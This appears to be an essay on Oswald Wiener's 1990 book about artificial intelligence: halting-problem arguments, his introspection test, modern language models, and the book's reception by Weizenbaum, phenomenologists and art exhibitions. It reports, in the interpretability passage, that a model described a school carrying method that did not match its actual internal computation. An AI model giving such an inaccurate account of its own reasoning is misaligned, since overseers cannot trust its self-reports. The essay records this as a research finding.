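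Wiener grants on page 87 that this looks like a final judgement on machine intelligence. He replies, in Mediamatic's translation, that human intelligence faces "exactly the same hurdles". He has no method guaranteed to find a suitable structure in every case, and he can't find regularities at will.

The halting problem arises when someone tries to fold a chain of signs. One could search for the shortest machine that produces a given chain by running all possible machines in order of length. Some will run forever without producing the chain, and no general procedure can identify all of these. A searcher with limited time therefore has to abandon some candidates on a guess. This fits Wiener's view that an organism finds structures case by case.

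Wiener's reply answers the simple objection. The theorem rules out a single procedure that works in all cases, but people use procedures that work in some cases, and we don't consider them unintelligent because they can't settle Goldbach's conjecture on demand. A machine could use such partial procedures too.

Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and Penrose, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), had a stronger argument. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved, and they claimed that a mathematician can see that this statement is true. Penrose later gave a version about programs that never stop. Suppose that a program A contains every reliable method mathematicians have for establishing that a program runs forever, and that A stops only when it has established this. Let K be the program that takes the text of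 any program and uses A to examine how that program behaves on its own text. If K stopped when run on its own text, A would have established, wrongly, that K never stops. So, if A is reliable, K runs forever and A never establishes that it does. But the reader has just established it, so A does not contain every reliable method.

Wiener's reply doesn't answer this argument. Lucas and Penrose claim only that for any given machine there is something a person can see and the machine cannot prove, not that people can solve every problem. Lucas could agree that Wiener has no method for finding structures, and add that mathematicians succeed without one. The weak point of their argument is the condition "if A is reliable". If A contained everything in a mathematician's head, it would be too large and complicated for anyone to know that it never makes a mistake. The mathematician could then say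 only that K runs forever if A is reliable, which a machine can also prove.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* notes that a person can work through the instructions of any Turing machine without insight or ingenuity. With enough time and paper, people can therefore do whatever these machines can, which partly supports Wiener. The dispute is over whether people can do more, and the halting problem doesn't settle it.

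"Exactly the same hurdles" is also slightly inaccurate. The theorem concerns machines with unlimited tape. A finite automaton left to itself must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so in principle one can always find out which will happen. In practice this doesn't help, because a memory of only 300 bits has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. If people are finite automata, as Wiener thought, their limits are size and time, like those of real computers.

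### A test for machine thought

According to Mediamatic, Wiener believed that only a mathematical theory of knowledge could prove that a machine thinks, and that people would always have to settle for conviction. He writes on page 97 that if someone showed him a machine that recognisably operates in processes like those he finds by introspection, he would "simply learn to live with the view that it thinks as I do".

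Wiener's test depends on how a machine arrives at its answers, rather than on the answers themselves, as Turing's does. *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026) similarly distinguishes how well a system performs a family of tasks from whether it has a compact, reusable internal organisation. The paper treats Turing's imitation game mainly as a probe of performance. It grants for the sake of argument that a purely mechanical mill, as Leibniz imagined it, might also perform well, but this would not settle whether the mill has that kind of organisation.

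Adding machines are a simple example. One machine could store the answers to all sums of two numbers from 0 to 999, which takes a million entries. Another could add digit by digit, using a table for two digits and a possible carry, which takes 200. Both give the same answers to these sums, but the second can also add numbers of any length, including 1,000 plus 1, for which the first has no entry.

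Wiener's test has two drawbacks. It tests whether a machine thinks as he does, so a machine that thought well in an unfamiliar way would fail. It also relies on introspection, through which he can observe only what he is conscious of. A machine could match all of that and still perceive similarity through quite different mechanisms. The perception of similarity matters most for creative thought, and he considered it inaccessible to self-observation.

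### The approaches he rejected in 2008

In his abstract for the Heinz von Foerster Gesellschaft, Wiener also rejected the alternatives to symbolic AI. He relied on the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget, who distinguished infants' sensorimotor intelligence, with which they learn to grasp and handle things before they can speak, from adolescents' formal intelligence, with which they can reason about mere possibilities. Wiener thought logic-based AI was wrong to start with formal intelligence. He quoted the claim that logical operations have a mental meaning only when they rest on the concrete operations that give them content.

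He also thought it was a mistake to try to get formal intelligence directly out of sensorimotor intelligence. One example was the work of Rodney Brooks, who built robots that moved around a room by reacting to their sensors, without a central model of the room. Another was the simulation of intelligence with conditional probabilities, which express how likely one thing is given another. He also rejected the "distributed information" of neural networks. He wrote that such work was not completely worthless, but that among mechanisms that perform equally well at first, only those that can readily develop into formal intelligence have a great future. He thought self-observation would indicate which ones these are.

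### The charges and today's systems

Today's language models combine two things Wiener rejected. They are neural networks, and their training begins with estimating how likely each next piece of a text is, given what came before. Wiener's 1990 criticisms were about quite different programs, so applying them to these models goes beyond his text, although he did warn Dany that nobody could predict where such "surface technology" would lead.

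In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Each model solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit. The problems are new every year, and full marks require a complete proof, which the models wrote in ordinary language.

This is hard to reconcile with the programmer's-head argument. No programmer wrote the steps of these proofs into the models, and because the problems were new, the models can't simply have copied the solutions from their training texts. Blind trial and error is also implausible. Even ten options at each of a hundred steps give 10^100 possible sequences, so the system must have had some way of selecting good steps. The results also count against Wiener's 2008 forecast, since distributed networks produced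 advanced formal reasoning and nobody used self-observation to select the networks.

A year earlier, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved three problems from the 2024 Olympiad by writing proofs for Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line. Lean handles signs only by their form, so it is a flat formalism of the kind Wiener criticised. It still checks proofs very well, so checking a proof evidently requires different abilities from finding one.

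By Wiener's own standard, a proof is still only an output, and one has to look at the process that produced it. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined a language model's process in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), where they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They identified features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that respond to something recognisable, and followed how these affect one another. One group of features computed the approximate sum. Another responded to a number ending in 6 together with a number ending in 9 and promoted answers ending in 5, which combined with the approximate sum to give 95.

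The same last-digit feature was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic, such as a list of references where the model had to predict a journal's year of publication, which can be calculated from the volume number. So the model could reuse a part of itself in a new setting, and the sign "36" called up more than its own shape. In this respect the model was less flat than MYCIN. But it had not learned the compact method of carrying that works for numbers of any length. The researchers' method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

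When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It gave the standard explanation for such sums, much as the shoppers did for their choice of stockings. Anyone applying Wiener's test to a machine therefore can't rely on the machine's account of its own thinking.

There is also evidence that models sometimes react to form alone. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), by Chantal Shaib, Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues, showed that language models learn to associate certain sentence patterns with certain subjects. A model may answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same grammatical pattern as "Where is Paris located?" The models tested are older than today's best, which may make this mistake less often. People also take in familiar phrases without unfolding them, but most would ask what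 the nonsense question meant.

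## How the book was read in the German-language debate and after

### Media theory at Merve

Merve was a small Berlin publisher of philosophy and cultural theory, so the book's first readers were probably more familiar with media theory than with programming. The book's editor, Peter Weibel, was an artist and media theorist who had known Wiener for a long time. Both took part in the 1968 performance at Vienna University that caused a scandal. Wiener lectured there on how speech and thought diverge, as Ferran (2026) recounts in *A.rtificial I.ntrospection O*, a review of an exhibition about Wiener.

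Twenty years later Weibel spoke at a symposium in Linz on the philosophy of new technology, which Merve had initiated. The other speakers were Jean Baudrillard, Hannes Böhringer, Vilém Flusser, Heinz von Foerster and Friedrich Kittler. Merve published the papers in 1989 with Ars Electronica, the Linz festival for art and technology. Lovink (1989), in *Philosophien der neuen Technologie*, found them solemn and thought they added little to the speakers' other work. All six speakers more or less agreed that technology had undermined the oppositions of subject and object and of mind and body. A second joint volume followed in 1990. Preikschat (1990), in *Im Netz der Systeme*, opened a review of it with the prospect of a network in which distinguishing transmitters from receivers no longer makes sense.

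Readers of these volumes would have found something familiar in Wiener, whose bio-adapter dissolves a person into equipment. But the media theorists wrote about what happens between people and their apparatus, while Wiener wanted to know what happens inside one thinker when a symbol calls up a structure. Baudrillard, for example, claimed that even the most intelligent machines cannot go beyond their own software or look at themselves with irony. Wiener would presumably have asked what a person does when he looks at himself with irony. Baudrillard's claim is only a guess until someone has tried to break this down into steps through self-observation, since a machine might be able to take the same steps.

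### Weizenbaum's moral attack

On 1 February 1990 the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum gave a lecture at the university in Klagenfurt titled *Künstliche Intelligenz als Endlösung der Menschenfrage* ("Artificial Intelligence as the Final Solution to the Human Question"). The title alludes to the Nazis' murder of the Jews, and he told his audience that he was well aware of speaking in a country that had taken part in it. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning parts of the user's sentences into questions, and he was alarmed at how readily people confided in it. ELIZA worked entirely with flat symbols, so he and Wiener could have agreed about programs of that kind, but in the lecture Weizenbaum attacked the goal of AI research and spent little time on its methods.

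Weizenbaum concentrated on *Mind Children*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued that the essence of a person is a pattern and a process in the head and body, and that the machinery supporting them is mere jelly. Weizenbaum explained the idea with a compact disc. A Beethoven quartet on a disc is one very long number, and the thousandth copy of a copy is as good as the first. If a person is also a pattern, a robot could take over that pattern in the same way. Moravec expected that within about forty years robots would manage better without people. Humanity would then disappear, but he thought this would be no great loss because the robots would carry on its culture.

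Weizenbaum didn't believe this could be done, but he considered feasibility unimportant. He had read about 25 reviews of Moravec's book and complained that they all discussed only whether the plan would work. He feared the idea itself, because people who think little would be lost if humanity disappeared may come to find nuclear war less terrible. At a seminar with Marvin Minsky some twenty years earlier, he recalled, someone had asked where the participants' loyalty would lie if humanity came into conflict with the intelligence in the universe, and only he had chosen humanity.

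He concluded that scientists should not do such research. To those who would appeal to academic freedom, he replied that scientists can investigate only a tiny fraction of all possible questions about nature, so they have to choose, and their criteria reflect the values of their society. Building an atomic bomb the size of a fountain pen would be an interesting problem, he said, but nobody should start work on it.

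Wiener accepted the premise that horrified Weizenbaum, at least as it applied to thinking, and he had imagined the bio-adapter two decades before *Mind Children*. He complained that AI researchers had not found the right mechanisms. If his own programme had succeeded, it would have brought Moravec's future closer.

Weizenbaum's argument doesn't refute the premise, because an idea can be both dangerous and true. It is stronger against Moravec's conclusion. Even if a process can run in another material, it doesn't follow that little is lost when the people it now runs in die out. How much is lost is a judgement about value, and someone who shared all of Wiener's views about mechanism could still have voted with Weizenbaum at the seminar.

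### The phenomenological critics

The philosopher Sybille Krämer raised a related worry in Cremers, Haberbeck and colleagues' *Künstliche Intelligenz* (1993), a volume for the Association of German Engineers. She pointed out that Enlightenment philosophers had included both the intellect and the will in the mind. Researchers who equate the mind with information processing separate intellectual abilities from moral ones, and she thought this too great a loss.

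In the same volume, Becker and Lischka criticised AI from the standpoint of phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live it. The editors dated their introduction June 1992, so the criticism appeared after Wiener's book. Becker and Lischka objected to the concept of representation, in which a thinking subject faces a finished world, forms mental pictures or descriptions of it, and operates on these. They relied on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people first know the world by moving and acting in it with their bodies, and that representations come later and get their meaning from this practical knowledge. One of Merleau-Ponty's examples is a typist who can find the letters by touch but may be unable to say where each one is on the keyboard.

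Wiener also thought that symbols depend on something deeper, but he took it to be a mechanism. He would have classed the typist's skill as a structure behind the screen, which someone might one day write down as a table of rules. Becker and Lischka thought that this kind of knowledge exists only in the relation between a living body and its surroundings, so a table describing one side of that relation would leave out what gives the knowledge meaning. The typist example doesn't settle the disagreement, because the skill depends on hands and a keyboard, and a robot could have both.

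The two positions come closest on the work of Jean Piaget. Becker and Lischka noted that Merleau-Ponty's thought was close to Piaget's, and Wiener later built on Piaget's work. Both sides were also dissatisfied with "AI without representation", the approach of Rodney Brooks's robots. Wiener doubted that such machines could develop into formal reasoners. Becker and Lischka granted the approach was useful for finding new ideas, but thought its supporters still treated the subject as the source of all meaning and neglected how subject and world act on each other.

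Becker and Lischka's other argument was political. Drawing on Michel Foucault and Bernhard Waldenfels, they described AI as an attempt to impose a general order on human practice. Developers of expert systems replace the varied ways in which specialists work with one standard, and discard whatever doesn't fit the technical model. Becker and Lischka thought that such an order can never be complete, because even someone who follows a rigid rule gives it an individual accent. This is a fair description of expert systems, but it doesn't show that people are anything other than machines, because the kind of open mechanism Wiener had in mind would also behave differently each time.

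The volume's editors, however, partly agreed with Wiener about self-observation. According to Cremers and colleagues, AI researchers take their assumptions about mental processes partly from their own introspection and partly from the literature in philosophy, psychology and other fields. This supports Wiener's claim that researchers already relied on self-observation, though he could fairly have objected that they did so casually and without a method.

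### The review in Mediamatic

Few reviews of the book are easy to find, although newspaper archives may well hold some from 1990 to 1992. The review in Mediamatic's online archive has no date or reviewer's name and credits only the translator, Kirsten Lee. Mediamatic reviewed the two Merve volumes from Linz in 1989 and 1990, so it probably covered Wiener's book soon after publication.

The reviewer opens with "Oswald Wiener is a machine" and continues the joke by regretting that readers learn so little about how the machine behaves when it dreams. The reviewer credits Wiener with supplying a structural model of thought and outlining several things an AI machine would have to be able to do, but doubts that he has advanced intelligence research much by observing that problems must be solved "case by case" and that someone must find generative mechanisms far deeper than Chomsky's. The reviewer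 calls the text "tedious and not exactly user-friendly" and often had the impression that there would have been easier ways to find the evidence.

The doubt about "case by case" is justified, because a programmer learns from the phrase that no universal recipe exists, but not what to do in any particular case. The outline of what a machine would need is more useful, because a researcher can at least check whether a program has structures that it can unfold. At the end the reviewer recommends the book to followers of AI who want to know how poets think about their field, and to a limited degree to poets. This is odd, since the reviewer takes Wiener's technical claims seriously in the summary, but Wiener often met with this reaction. Mikuláš quotes his remark that his audiences, otherwise rather diverse, had mostly expected the poet and not the thinker.

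### "More valued than understood"

Rolf Herken tried to explain this reaction in his foreword to the 1996 collection, from which Mikuláš quotes. Herken wrote that Wiener's main readers, literary scholars, valued him more than they understood him. They enjoyed his imagery and saw no need to look for systematic insights behind it. Reading him properly would have required further learning, which most of them regarded as an imposition. Scientists, according to Herken, easily ignored work by someone whose way of looking at a problem was completely unusual in their profession.

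Herken was an interested party, since he was introducing the book. But he knew the technical side, having edited a large survey volume on the universal Turing machine in 1988, and there is some evidence for what he wrote about literary scholars. Mikuláš cites Gerda Elisabeth Moser, who wrote in 1994 that Wiener went into the computer business after finishing his novel and still worked in it. But Wiener wrote much of the novel while employed at Olivetti and left the company before the book came out. Röller calls the Turing machine a formalism that can decide whether an idea can be translated into a finite computation. Turing's machine defines what a computation is, but it can't decide whether an idea can be translated into one, and the halting problem limits what it can decide even about finished programs.

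Scholars who do cite *Probleme der künstlichen Intelligenz* tend to use it to explain Wiener's novel *die verbesserung von mitteleuropa*. Mikuláš quotes the passage on determinism in an article about the novel. Daniel Irrgang, introducing Röller's essay, applies a sentence from the 1990 text to the bio-adapter. In that sentence, Wiener says that he is realising a machine because it does something he once did himself. The sentence also fits Wiener's test for machine thought, in which he would compare a machine's processes with his own, but Irrgang doesn't pursue this.

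Herken's view of the scientists is harder to judge, because one of them, the computer scientist Makowsky, reviewed Wiener with obvious pleasure, though the book was the 1998 textbook on Turing machines rather than Probleme der künstlichen Intelligenz. He called it competent and praised it for avoiding misleading analogies to Escher's drawings or Bach's fugues. He thought that Douglas Hofstadter, Roger Penrose and David Deutsch, who had all written famous popular books, could learn a good deal from it. Readers have to work slowly with pencil and paper, and learn the theory of computability almost in passing. He found the software on the accompanying diskette disappointing and no help to beginners.

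Makowsky's praise doesn't extend to the 1990 book. The theory of Turing machines was settled mathematics, so he could check whether Wiener and his co-authors had got it right, and he cited the two computer scientists among them as a guarantee of quality. He was sympathetic to the larger project and suspected that the brain works essentially like many small, interconnected Turing machines. But he didn't examine whether self-observation can reveal how these machines work. His review suggests that scientists had little trouble reading Wiener when he wrote about their own subject, which is compatible with Herken's diagnosis.

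### The later books

In the collected writings of 1996, Wiener tried to make the model of thought more exact. According to Röller, he spent part of the 1990s working out how to express the psychologists' concept of a "scheme", a reusable pattern of action or thought, in terms of Turing machines. By the time *Selbstbeobachtung* appeared in 2015, a group had formed around him that practised self-observation and shared notes. Their premise was that a mental image is a programmed sequence that guides the movement of signs, not a static reflection.

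Röller admires the group for making do with fragments and for its scepticism towards theories that self-observation cannot test. But Wiener had held that the perception of similarity is inaccessible to self-observation, so no theory of how it works could be tested this way. The group would have to relax its requirement or give up on explaining the step that Wiener's account of creativity most depends on.

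Wiener, Eder and colleagues returned to the relation between symbols and machines in *Oswald Wiener's Theory of Thought*, published in 2023, after Wiener's death. It contains three conversations with him, his last major essay, "Cybernetics and Ghosts", and essays by Michael Schwarz, Thomas Raab and Thomas Eder, who writes about memorising an ode by Hölderlin. One of the conversations takes up the "grounding problem", a term that goes back to Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, published in the same year as Wiener's Merve book. Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean something to the system itself, when their meaning seems to come from the people who interpret them. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, who can only go from one meaningless sign to the next.

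Harnad's complaint is very close to Wiener's argument about the programmer's head. Harnad proposed to connect elementary symbols to things in the world through learned sensory categories, and thought neural networks might learn these categories. Wiener looked instead for procedures that could generate what a symbol stands for. Harnad's paper, written in English for cognitive scientists, became a standard reference, so scientists evidently did not find the complaint too strange. Wiener's language, publisher and method probably limited his readership more than the complaint did.

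In 1990 Wiener aimed to describe introspection in terms of automata theory. His later aim of contrasting the two is easier to defend, because if an observed feature of thinking, such as a sudden jump, has no good counterpart in an automaton, that counts as a result rather than a difficulty. In the statement that Schwarz and colleagues quote, he also asks how well automata capture the essential features of thought, what they abstract from in natural processes and how strongly, and even what would count as a "fairly satisfactory" match.

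The publisher printed several endorsements for the book. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach wrote that Wiener's thinking belongs to a parallel universe in which "computer scientists are philosophers of mind" and cybernetics never died. He found it very timely in a debate between engineers who know no philosophy and humanities scholars who know no science. The Heidelberg psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs called it more relevant than ever as simulations of subjectivity become more successful. Endorsements are meant to promote a book, and neither man names a claim of Wiener's that he thinks is correct. They would probably choose different ones, since Bach regards the mind as a kind of computation and Fuchs has long argued against that view.

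### Exhibitions and talks

In his last years, Wiener's views on AI reached the public mainly through the art world. In June 2019 he gave a talk called "Intelligenz und Intelligenzattrappen" ("Intelligence and Dummy Intelligences") at the Kunstverein Hannover, an art association. Isaeva (2019), in *Vorträgsreihe zur Künstlichen Intelligenz*, announced that he would ask whether AI was merely "stupidity at a high level" rather than an extension of human creativity.

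From May to September 2026, an art gallery in Graz held an exhibition on Wiener's ideas. The exhibits Ferran describes include drawings that Maria Lassnig made between 1976 and 1979, following Wiener's spoken instructions. She noted her responses on them, including what came to mind when she heard the word "dog". The Würzburg psychologists set similar tasks, but Lassnig could draw what she noticed instead of having to put it into words. Wiener was therefore collecting other people's observations well before the 1990 book, though a painter's drawings are hard to compare with anyone else's. Another exhibit shows how Wiener divided two cubes into eight pieces each.

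Halle für Kunst Steiermark's *A.rtificial I.ntrospection O* (2026) connects Wiener's objections to the Turing test with today's language models. The curators write that, for him, language does not organise consciousness, and that current technology therefore cannot simulate it. They also stress his interest in the dandy, whose attitude, they write, assumes that people and their inner lives are not fully explicable. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the mechanical view of consciousness in the 1990 book. Ferran quotes a more careful formulation from a 2017 lecture, in which Wiener called dandyism "a very specific form of resistance to the idea that I am explainable". This fits the book better, because a person can resist an idea while suspecting that it is true.

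Recent discussion of the 1990 book is hard to find. The curators name the 1969 novel but refer only to "subsequent texts", and Ferran doesn't discuss the 1990 book either. Wiener was an early and well-informed critic of an existing field. AI research was about ten years old when he wrote his first notes on it, and he later rejected neural networks. Journalists, however, have preferred to present him as a prophet. ORF's obituary called him a *Vordenker*, an intellectual forerunner, of artificial intelligence, and Huber (2026), in *Selbstseher mit Weitblick*, reported on the Graz exhibition under a headline saying that Austria's avant-garde had foreseen AI.
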